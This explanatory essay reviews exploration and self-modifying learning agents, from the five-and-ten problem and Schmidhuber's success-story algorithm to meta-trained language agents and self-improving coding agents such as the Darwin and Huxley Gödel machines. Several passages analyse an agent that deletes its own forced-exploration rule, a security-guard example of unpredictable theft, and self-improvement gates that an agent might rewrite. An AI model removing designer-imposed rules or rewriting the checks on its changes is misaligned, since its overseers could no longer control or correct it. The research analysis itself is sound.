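In another of Schwarz's cases, someone would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only while they don't know who the villain is. Reading a summary first spoils the novel, and firmly resolving to read it anyway doesn't bring back the suspense. Some physical experiments have a similar problem. If the gasoline robot had to puncture a depot's tank to find out how full it was, no rule for using the measurement would recover the fuel that leaked out. The machine can still evaluate such an experiment, but only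 if its axioms describe what the measurement does to the tank.

### Forced exploration

An agent that would use every result well may still avoid an experiment because it reasons badly about actions it doesn't take. This can happen to an agent that knows its own program. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

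Suppose the agent searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it proves that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider the statement P, "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If P were provable, an agent that searched for long enough would find the proof and take the five. It would then get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can carry out this reasoning in its own proof system, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it then proves P and takes the five.

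More thinking doesn't help, because the conclusion is true given what the agent does. In the two-arm problem, an agent of this kind might prove that it would get nothing from arm B, and the proof would hold because the agent never pulled arm B.

Schmidhuber's target theorem seems to avoid this trap. It compares the two settings of switchbit, and the utility function gives each resulting state a value even if the machine never reaches it. However, this comparison relies on a clean division between the machine's state and its environment, which Demski and Garrabrant think a real agent lacks.

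Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To calculate the expected reward of an action, they may average over the cases in which they take it. If an agent is certain that it won't take the action, this means dividing by zero. A little uncertainty avoids the division by zero, but the result can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, even though it has no evidence about the path itself.

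Forced exploration is meant to provide that evidence. As in epsilon-greedy, the agent takes every action with some small probability, so that its expectations are based on what actually happened. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about turning right on purpose from a forced turn to the right. To keep exploration unpredictable, they suggest a simple rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

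The agent doesn't always learn the right lessons this way. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare, random theft may go well for the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. A guard whose normal policy was to steal would never get the job. The exploring agent learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, which is a poor guide to what would happen if it adopted stealing as its policy.

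A self-modifying agent has another reason to do without forced exploration. After one failed trial in the twenty-pull problem, an agent with our prior expects to lose about 0.36 on any further pull of B, and by the Bellman equation, it can't expect to recover all of this from what it learns. It therefore considers each forced pull a mistake and, in Demski and colleagues' terms, doesn't trust the later version of itself that will make the pull. Deleting the rule that forces these pulls raises its expected utility, and a Gödel machine with suitable axioms could prove this and delete the rule.

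If the prior is accurate, deleting the rule is an improvement. But the rule was meant for agents whose estimates of untried actions are wrong, and these agents use the same estimates to decide whether to keep it. An agent that has wrongly concluded that B gives no reward will see even more reason to delete the rule than one with an accurate prior. The realistic value function of Everitt and colleagues does not prevent this, because it makes the agent judge changes by its current utility function and beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

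The designer could put the rule where the agent can't change it. A Gödel machine already has parts that switchprog may not overwrite, such as the clock. Another could be a circuit that occasionally replaces the chosen arm with a random one. The machine would presumably treat the circuit as a fault in its surroundings and plan around it. But it would still receive the rewards from the random pulls as inputs, and these could correct a false belief about B as long as e kept storing them.

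## Judging changes to exploration by their results

A learner can also change how it explores, then decide from its rewards whether to keep the change. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) described such a learner six years before the Gödel machine. It needs only a clock, a running total of its rewards and a way to restore its old program, without a prior or axioms about its surroundings.

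### The success-story algorithm

The learner runs once, from time 0 to time T, and R(t) is the total reward it has received by time t. Its policy can modify itself. Before each change, the learner saves the affected parts of the policy on a stack, a pile of records that a program can add to or remove from only at the top.

From time to time, the learner evaluates its changes. If they pass, it adds a checkpoint to the stack, recording the time and the total reward so far, and any later changes go on top. At an evaluation at time t, let t′ be the time of the latest checkpoint and t″ the time of the one below it, or 0 if there is none. The changes made since t′ survive if

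[R(t) − R(t′)] / (t − t′) > [R(t) − R(t″)] / (t − t″)

If they fail, the learner restores the policy it had at t′, removes that checkpoint and repeats the test one level down.

Suppose the learner set checkpoints at step 100, when it had 50 points, and at step 200, when it had 110. At step 300 it has 165 points. It has earned 0.55 points per step since step 200 but 0.575 since step 100, so it undoes everything it changed after step 200. Because 0.575 is higher than its average of 0.55 over all 300 steps, it keeps the changes made between steps 100 and 200 and adds a new checkpoint at step 300.

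After every evaluation, the surviving checkpoints t₁, t₂, … therefore satisfy the success-story criterion:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)] / (t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)] / (t − t₂) < …

Reward per unit of time has to rise from each checkpoint to the next. This time includes computation, so a change that makes the learner think for too long lowers the reward rate used to judge it. A change also gets credit for everything the learner earns after later changes, which is fair if it made them possible. Any later evaluation can undo a change.

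The policy can influence when evaluations happen. In one version, the policy is a table of probabilities for simple instructions. One instruction raises a probability in the table, and another postpones the next evaluation until the learner has received a certain number of rewards. The learner cannot lower any probability below 0.001, so it never entirely stops trying new changes.

Schmidhuber and colleagues gave this version five arithmetic functions to learn, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it computed the last one almost perfectly. They estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. Only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications survived. It modified itself far more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when it had little left to learn. The researchers had not programmed that schedule, but they admit it is hard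 to tell how far the learner had learnt to use self-modification.

### Seven goals in a maze

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what the undoing contributes, because they ran the same learner with and without it. An agent had to find programs that would take it from a fixed starting point to several goals in a 23-by-23 maze. It began with four goals and was given another, harder one after every ten rounds, up to seven goals in round 40. The agent could sense only whether the way was clear ahead, to the left or to the right.

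It used a version of Levin's Universal Search to look for programs. Whenever a program reached a goal, the learner made that program's instructions more probable in later searches. The success-story algorithm could undo these adjustments. The table gives the total number of steps over all forty rounds, with the best learning rate for each method.

| When a new goal joined the set | Without undoing | With undoing |
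|---|---|---|
| The learner reset its probabilities | 1.67 million | 1.05 million |
| The learner kept its probabilities | 1.82 million | 0.87 million |

Keeping old lessons slowed the ordinary learner overall but sped up the learner with the success-story algorithm. By the end, the learner with the algorithm had kept 63 modifications, compared with 996 for the ordinary learner. Search that learned nothing from earlier goals was far slower than either. It needed about 39 million steps for just the first round with each of the four sets, compared with 0.67 million for the best method.

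Undoing adjustments helped the learner after it found the fifth goal. The learner then strongly favoured the shortest program that reached that goal, which was a poor starting point for finding the sixth. When too little new reward followed, the algorithm undid some of the adjustments. This reduced the excessive exploitation and broadened the search enough for the learner to find the sixth goal sooner.

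These conditions were favourable, however, because the agent returned to the start before each new program and the same goals came up again for at least ten rounds. The algorithm also made the learner much less sensitive to its learning rate, which may matter more in practice than the gain at the best rate.

### Why it would undo a sensible experiment

Suppose that the learner in the two-arm problem has pulled arm A twenty times, for 12 points, and adds a checkpoint. It then replaces e with e′, which tries B once and keeps it only after a success. The trial fails. Over its twenty pulls e′ earns 11.4, or 0.57 per pull, while the average over all forty pulls is 0.585. The rewrite fails the test, and the learner undoes it. (The rate since t′ exceeds the rate since t″ only if it also exceeds the rate between them, so the test amounts to comparing 0.57 with the earlier 0.6.)

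The success-story algorithm would undo the rewrite even if it waited longer to evaluate it. After n pulls, one a failed trial of B and the rest pulls of A, the average reward is 0.6 × (n − 1)/n, which is always below 0.6. The algorithm evaluates the rewrite by its value in hindsight, even though e′ had the higher expected utility when the learner adopted it.

If B is the only unknown arm, undoing e′ does little harm, because the learner will pull A either way. But the algorithm restores the old policy, so if e′ had stored the trial's result in the policy, that result is lost and the learner may run the same trial again.

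Undoing e′ does more harm if e′ is a general rule for dealing with new arms. Suppose that the learner plays many games of twenty pulls, each with a new arm B, and that it tests the rule only once, against the 12 points a game that it earned from A. The chance that the rule survives depends on how many games it has played by then:

| Rule | Average per game | Survives after 1 game | After 100 games | After 900 games |
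|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try B once, keep it after a success | 12.285 | 27% | 75% | 98% |
| Always choose B | 8.2 | 30% | almost never | almost never |

After one game, the much worse rule is slightly more likely to survive, because it gains from every good B, while the sensible rule misses one in ten. After 900 games, the test nearly always judges both rules correctly. The criterion therefore becomes reliable if the learner faces many similar choices and waits long enough before judging. If the learner evaluated the rules after every game, it would often remove the sensible rule after an early run of bad luck, before the average could recover.

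The gasoline robot can't average over its trips in this way if it gets only one chance to explore the next valley. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the learner must judge each change from a single example, the reward per unit of time since the change was made. They mention bandit theory only in a note, where they say its theorems don't apply to their more general setting.

The criterion also doesn't separate a change's effect on reward from other causes. If arm A started paying 0.7 just after the rewrite, the nineteen pulls after the failed trial would earn 13.3 points. The average over all twenty pulls would be 0.665, so e′ would survive. If reward instead keeps falling whatever the learner does, no change can survive. They call such environments "unfriendly" and say that the algorithm makes little sense there.

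In his Gödel machine report, Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory than the older success-story algorithm, because the latter only measures the usefulness of changes already made and doesn't necessarily favour provably optimal ones. This is true, but a Gödel machine without a prior for B may stay with A for its whole lifetime. A learner using the success-story algorithm will eventually try something else, and if B is good, it will probably keep it.

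### Learning to explore across many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning builds the repetition into training. An outer process adjusts a learner to do well on average across many different tasks, and within each task the learner adapts using what it has seen so far. Because the outer process evaluates a way of exploring by its average result over thousands of tasks, one unlucky trial has little effect.

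If the training tasks were two-arm games and arm B was good in three games out of ten, the policy with the highest average reward would be the Bayes-optimal one. The learner would not need to be given a prior, because the mix of training games would serve as one. Ordinary training might not find this policy.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give an objective for learners that get several attempts at the same task. Let gₙ be the reward from attempt n, counting from 0 and with later steps discounted in the usual way. The learner maximises the expected value of

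g₀ + γ g₁ + γ² g₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later attempts count. During training, each action receives credit for the reward that follows it in the same attempt, plus γ times the reward from the next attempt, γ² times the reward from the one after, and so on. The training then makes actions with above-average credit more likely.

Exploratory steps get too little credit if they are judged only by their own reward. The first pull of B earns only 0.41 on average, so a method that judged it this way would favour A's 0.6. In a maze, an attempt spent looking around may earn nothing, even though it leads to a quick success in the next attempt.

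Suppose a learner has two attempts at a task and stops once it succeeds. If it guesses, it succeeds with probability 0.4 on each attempt. If it mostly explores on the first attempt, it succeeds with probability 0.1 on that attempt and 0.9 on the second. If success on the second attempt is discounted by a factor γ, guessing is worth 0.4 + 0.24γ and exploring is worth 0.1 + 0.81γ, so exploring is better only if γ is above about 0.53.

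Even with the right credit, training can get stuck. A learner that hasn't yet learnt to use the result of a trial will try B once and go back to A even if B did better, which earns less on average than never trying B. Training will then discourage the trial before the learner learns to use its result.

Earlier designs dealt with these problems in different ways. In RL², which Duan and colleagues proposed in 2016, the learner is a neural network whose memory carries over between attempts and is wiped when the task changes. The network's fixed connections then work as a learning algorithm. In a 2017 design, the learner adapts to each task by adjusting its connections after a few attempts. Stadie and colleagues extended this design in E-MAML by crediting those first attempts with the reward the learner earns after the adjustment. First-Explore, which Norman and Clune proposed in 2023, trains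 one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy gets credit for how much its discoveries help the other policy, so it doesn't have to earn any reward itself.

### Language models that explore too little, or confirm too much

Much of the recent work applies the same idea to language-model agents, which choose actions by generating text and can keep a record of earlier attempts in their prompts. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) found that models rarely explored robustly in bandit problems. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews that result and later ones, including a 2025 finding that models with extended reasoning behave more like people in simple bandits but still struggle to explore purposefully in complex environments.

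Newer models still have trouble. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five of them a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidate proteins and a budget of 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and at the end the model had to nominate the best candidate. On an artificial landscape where the best candidate was worth 8.76, the results were:

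| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The differences in value are small here, but they were much larger on data from a real protein. On that data, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates and ended with a value of 0.84, while the scripted rule reached 6.09. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.36, though Karim and Keon regard its lead as uncertain.

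The three models that re-tested most still used at least half of their measurements for re-tests when every reading was exact and a second one added no information. These models seem to have run out of new candidates worth trying, since re-testing fell when they received a list of untried ones. Giving them a summary of their own readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points.

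The comparison slightly favours the scripted rule, because Karim and Keon looked at the runs and then chose the number of re-tests that gave it the best results. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to plan their measurements, though they might be able to in a real laboratory.

Training an agent only on task success can make it worse at exploring. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, Qwen3-4B was much better at the tasks, but the share it discovered when exploring without one fell to 18.8%.

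### Training them to explore

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their objective, setting γ to 0.6 by default. The agent had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a short reflection after every failure, which it could read during the next attempt. The table compares its success rates with those of the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Meta-trained, first attempt | Meta-trained, within three |
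|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, simulated shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained agent did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but much better by the third. It gave up some early success to gather information, which is a bad trade if there is only one attempt. The ordinary agent gained little from trying again, probably because it tended to repeat the same moves.

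Sokoban is a slightly odd case because the whole board is visible, so the agent has no hidden facts to discover. Its improvement there presumably comes from learning to recover from its own mistakes. In all three tasks, the agent did slightly better when it kept only its reflections and discarded the full record of its earlier attempts.

A harder test is whether an agent can explore in games unlike those it trained on. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Each agent played the same game three times in a row, and its reward was the number of times it succeeded. They report that a trained Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2 on the new games and did much better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement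 learning. This is better evidence of a general skill than improvement on familiar games, although both test games also require the player to infer something hidden from feedback.

These objectives differ in how they treat early failures. When the objective counts successes over three attempts, a failed first attempt lowers the score, though it can offset some of that loss by helping the agent succeed in the other two. *MAGE* (2026) uses only the reward from the last attempt, so earlier failures don't lower the score. That suits a practice session, but not a series of attempts in which every failure matters.

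Another approach rewards exploration directly. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one exploration run for every five task runs, and in the exploration runs rewarded it for the share of important facts it discovered. Its average success rate rose to 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. When both agents could explore before receiving a task, the rates were 79.5% and 73.5%. The agent trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first, so agents also seem to have to learn how to use what they find. The method is limited because somebody has to list the important facts before the agent can be rewarded for discovering them.

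*ECHO* (2026) instead rewards each question an agent asks by how much the answer reduces its uncertainty at that point. In a game of choosing clues, agents trained this way asked fewer useless questions than agents trained on final success. As with Orseau's information-seeking agents, such a reward may lead an agent to learn things it will never need.

### What has to be repeatable

This training works only if the agent can attempt the same task more than once. Jiang and colleagues return it to the same starting position after each failure, while Lin and colleagues let the starting position vary but keep the rules fixed. If the rules changed between attempts, the agent would have no reason to explore in the first, because its discoveries would be out of date by the second.

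Training also has to repeat the whole series of attempts. Jiang and colleagues ran eight series for each task and compared their rewards to see which early moves had led to higher rewards later. Attempts within a series can't run at the same time, because each depends on the one before, so training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts. A program must also be able to check success, which is easy in MineSweeper and much harder for most real work.

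The tasks an agent meets later must resemble its training tasks in some useful way. In a simulated household, Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of task out of the training. The meta-trained agent succeeded at 81.0% of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the ordinary agent. It still did worse on both than on any kind of task it had trained on. An agent trained on games where three arms in ten are good will explore too much in a game where almost all of them are poor.

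Restarting can also teach an agent to take too many risks. If a simulated robot drives over a cliff and then begins a new attempt at the top, it loses one attempt. With γ at 0.6 and two attempts left, it may well learn that looking over the edge is worthwhile, even though a real robot that fell while following the same policy would not get the other two attempts.

The trainers could avoid this by simulating thousands of robot lives and treating each whole life as one attempt, with no restart after a fall. No individual robot would learn from its own destruction, but the training would favour policies that explored only as much as a robot with only one life could risk. It would compare average lifetime rewards, much as a Gödel machine compares expected utilities, but with a simulator instead of axioms. If the simulator left out the cliff, the robot would have no reason to avoid it, just as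 a Gödel machine would have no reason to avoid falling if its axioms didn't cover falling.

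## Coding agents that experiment on their own code

A coding agent can take risks that the gasoline robot cannot. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which contains the instructions, the tools for reading and editing files, and the rules for calling the model. Since the agent's job is to edit programs, it can edit this one too. Researchers can copy the program, run the copy on a task, see whether it succeeds, and then reset everything. A bad version wastes some computing time, but the next version can start afresh.

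Several recent systems improve coding agents in this way. Some take their name from the Gödel machine, but none has a proof searcher. An agent writes a changed copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy on programming tasks. Here e' is the program being tested, whereas in Schmidhuber's passage it is a program that runs experiments on its surroundings. Each version of the code is like a bandit arm with an unknown success rate, and running it on one task is like one pull. The system can also create new arms, which an agent in an ordinary bandit problem can't do.

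### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared in 2025. The system starts with one coding agent and stores the versions it produces in an archive. To make a new version, it picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with higher scores and fewer working children. The parent modifies its own code, and the system tests the child and adds it to the archive. An agent with a mediocre score can still become a parent much later, so a change that is useless by itself may prove useful in combination with another. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the system raised its success rate from 14.2% to 30.7%.

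The score measures how well an agent solves tasks now, which may poorly predict how good its descendants will be. The machine also tests every new version as soon as it exists, even when testing an older one would be more useful.

### Making a new version or testing an old one

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its agents form a tree, with the initial agent at the root and each new version attached to the agent that wrote it. At every step, the system either has an agent write a modified version of itself or tests an existing agent on one more task. The older systems could keep testing a new agent that had failed nine tasks in a row while giving no tests to an older agent with some successes.

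To choose which agent to expand, the system estimates its clade metaproductivity. A clade, a term that Wang and colleagues take from the biologist Julian Huxley, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected success rate of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max over a′ in C(a) of U(a′) ]

Here C(a) is the final clade of agent a, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. This form assumes that the system can recognise the best agent at the end. An agent can have a low score but a high clade metaproductivity, for example if its latest change made it better at editing code but not yet at the tasks.

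Nobody knows the true value during the search, so the system pools the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimate = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent P has passed 6 of its 10 tests and its only child has passed 2 of 10. Agent Q has passed 4 of 10, but its two children have passed 7 of 10 and 13 of 20. P has the better score, but its clade has passed 8 of 20 tests, or 0.40, while Q's has passed 24 of 40, or 0.60. The system would therefore favour expanding Q.

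The definition refers to the best agent in the clade, but the estimate is an average. The system narrows this gap by testing successful agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The effect is small in Q's clade, where the plain average of the three success rates is 0.583 and the pooled estimate is 0.60. The best agent's rate is 0.70.

The system doesn't always expand the agent with the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible success rate for each agent from the distribution

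Beta( τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures) )

and picking the agent with the highest draw. For expansion, it counts the passes and failures of the whole clade, and for evaluation only the agent's own. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it is 1 at the start, 2 halfway through and 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. A larger τ leaves the average of the distribution unchanged but makes it narrower. With the results above, P's draw beats Q's about 7% of the time when τ is 1, and almost never when τ is 10.

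Ordinary Thompson sampling ignores the horizon. This schedule roughly accounts for it by making the system act as if it had more evidence than it does. With a tenth of the budget left, an agent that has passed its only test gets draws close to 0.67, as though it had taken nearly thirty tests.

A separate rule decides when to add an agent. If N is the number of tests so far, the system expands whenever

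N^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the tree

and otherwise evaluates. The idea comes from research on bandit problems with infinitely many arms, where an agent has to divide its pulls between arms it knows and new ones. After 100 tests the tree has about 16 agents, and after 800 about 55. New agents arrive every ten or eleven tests at the first of these points and every 24 or so at the second. By the end, each agent has had an average of fewer than fifteen tests.

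That average matters because the system runs many tests at once, and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse. The bias toward easy tasks had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but most agents in a tree of this size never get that many.

### Two tasks in sixty

Wang and colleagues tested how well the estimate predicts the best success rate that each agent's descendants reached, using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They excluded the test results that would have made the comparison circular. The estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with that success rate, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin machine's score and 0.444 for the score used by an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA).

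These correlations give more weight to predictions with more tests behind them. Without the weights, they are 0.512, 0.406 and 0.444, so the Huxley machine's lead is much smaller. On Polyglot, its lead is large either way, with a correlation of 0.626 with weights and 0.873 without.

All three systems then started from the same agent, with the same language models and a limit of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
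|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley machine's agent solved 34, the Darwin machine's 32 and SICA's 30. SICA kept running into errors after 360 tests and stopped modifying itself. A lead of two tasks is weak evidence that one agent is better, since the score of an agent that solves 55% of such tasks on average would typically vary by about four between random sets of 60. The difference in speed is harder to attribute to chance, as the Huxley machine needed 517 processor-hours for its tests and the Darwin machine needed 1,231.

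The benchmark has also lost much of its standing. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and said in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI (2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September in *SWE-bench Verified*.

A longer run provides better evidence that the Huxley machine finds real improvements. With 8,000 tests on the full benchmark, it raised a stronger initial agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried both agents on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. The initial agent solved 34.8% and the new one 40.1%, a difference of eleven tasks. SWE-agent, a human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same language model, one task fewer than the new agent.

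The Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine looks less secure. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports new runs of both on 60 tasks from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Their scores differed by about one task with each of two language models. With the first, the Huxley machine averaged 88.3% over three runs and the Darwin machine 86.7%. With the second, in a single run each, the Darwin machine led 50.0% to 48.3%.

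### What Theorem 1 leaves out

The Huxley machine's connection with Schmidhuber's design depends on a theorem. Theorem 1 states that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity of every agent could do exactly what a Gödel machine would do, given some assumptions:

- Only the final agent's success rate counts, and the machine receives no reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so the result of running an agent on a task doesn't depend on when the test happens or on what happened earlier.
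- Proofs use none of the budget, which the machine knows, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit.
- The prover knows the utility function, and so how good any given agent is.

The machine in the theorem is given a parent, its child and the remaining budget. It keeps one of the two agents, which then writes the next child. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of the last pair. A discarded agent can't come back, so the final agent must come from the clade of the agent the machine keeps. The expected final result of keeping an agent is therefore that agent's clade metaproductivity, and a system that has both values can choose the larger. Wang and colleagues describe the proof as a simple observation. The oracle supplies the hard part, which is the kind of value an agent would otherwise have to work out with a Bellman equation.

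Coding agents that experiment on their own code avoid most of what makes an experiment difficult to justify. Schmidhuber's original machine has one life, so every trial and proof takes time it could have used to earn reward. In the two-arm problem, trying arm B loses 0.19 on average for the same reason. A trial would lose nothing if only a choice made after the last pull counted.

In the theorem, the prover already knows how good each agent is, so Wang and colleagues leave evaluation out of the available actions. The machine still can't be sure what the next child will be like, but it never has to decide whether learning more is worth a unit of its budget.

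The working system makes that decision hundreds of times, using Thompson sampling, the schedule for τ and the exponent of 0.6. These choices may be sensible, but Theorem 1 doesn't justify them or limit how far the pooled estimate may be from the true value. Thompson sampling was also designed for problems where every pull earns a reward. When only the final choice matters, it might be better to use the last tests to separate the two leading agents than to keep testing whichever is ahead.

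### Keeping versions that look worse

The agents in the Darwin and Huxley machines can't change the rules that decide which of them to expand or test. Zhang and colleagues give their agents more control. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which writes new versions of the whole program, including itself. The Darwin machine instead uses a fixed routine to examine past results and choose what the agent should improve.

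They ran the system on two jobs outside ordinary programming. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to design the rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. They also ran it without its archive, so that each new hyperagent replaced its parent, and with a meta agent that could not change. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks over five runs of 100 rounds.

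| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| With a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The archive clearly helped, but it was compared with a weak alternative, in which the system kept every new version, however bad. Even the success-story algorithm, which keeps a single line of versions, would have undone changes that lowered its reward. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether an archive is better than always returning to the best version so far. The zeros for paper review are also a little misleading, because the initial agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the improvement came from correcting that.

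The hyperagents wrote code to record their scores and store notes for later versions, much like the memories that Schmidhuber wanted his initial e to keep. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly, down from 61% two versions earlier, and attributed this to an overcorrection in between. The skill of making improvements also carried over to another subject. When Zhang and colleagues moved the meta agents to grading mathematical proofs, with an untrained task agent, the median score rose by 0.620 over 50 rounds, while the original meta agent produced no median gain.

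In the main experiments, however, the rule for selecting parents stayed fixed, so the hyperagents could not change how the system explored. Zhang and colleagues report only preliminary results with a rule the system could edit.

### Rewriting the search during the search

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows such changes in the middle of a run. Its agent searches for programs that score well on a problem, such as a fast routine for a graphics chip, and has a fixed number of attempts. It chooses how many to make before it next reviews its progress. At a review, it can change how it selects parent programs, which programs it keeps, how it diagnoses failures, and how it conducts reviews.

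Suppose the agent has spent most of its attempts on the descendants of one successful program, and the gains are shrinking. It could write a tool that measures how much each branch has gained per attempt, and then a selection rule that favours promising branches it has neglected. If the new rule doesn't help, the agent can remove it and keep the programs and results it has collected.

This is closer to what Schmidhuber's passage describes, because the agent uses its records to change how it explores. But it judges each change by what happens afterwards, and it cannot alter the official scoring program or its total number of attempts. On ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten algorithm-design problems, Ahmed and colleagues report that it achieved the best result on every problem and averaged 20.5% above EvoX, a system that can revise only certain parts of its search. On KernelBench, it was best on three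 of four workloads.

### How much a set of tests can support

A system that tests many versions on the same tasks will eventually find one that does well by luck. If 55 agents each had a 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 65% on 60 tasks.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), a separate group from the Huxley machine's, prove a general result in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. An agent can learn reliably from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach by modifying itself has limited capacity. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way.

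For example, an agent might separate points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can divide any d + 1 points in every possible way. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually fit any data, and it can no longer infer anything about the next point from a good fit. Requiring a proof before each change doesn't prevent this if the agent only has to prove an immediate gain on the evidence it already has. Schmidhuber's target theorem requires more, since it covers reward over the rest of the machine's life.

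Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a modification only if it passes two gates. The new version must stay within a family of capacity K that somebody fixed beforehand. Its error on n separate validation examples must also be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is now a chosen margin and ε is roughly

√( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

With probability of at least about 1 − δ, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ.

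The requirement is strict. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, a capacity of 10, a δ of 0.05 and sixty examples give an ε of about 0.47, so an agent would have to reduce its error by more than 93 percentage points to pass. Detecting a five-point improvement would take about 21,000 examples.

These figures are limits for the worst possible data, and modern language models often generalise far better than such limits suggest. The theorem also assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed source, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, as in a bandit problem. The guarantee holds only while the agent can't weaken the gates, so if it can rewrite them, something else has to check those rewrites.

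### Searching without task scores

To avoid tailoring an agent to its tests, a system called ELITE, by Ren and colleagues, uses no task scores during the search. In each generation, the agent proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then reads the seven programs, works out which changes fit together, and writes one new version that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs and that its tools respond, but nobody tests it on a programming task until the search is over.

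The table shows average results over three runs with one language model. The Darwin and Huxley machines used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. All three systems were tested on the other two benchmarks only at the end.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tests during search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
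| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

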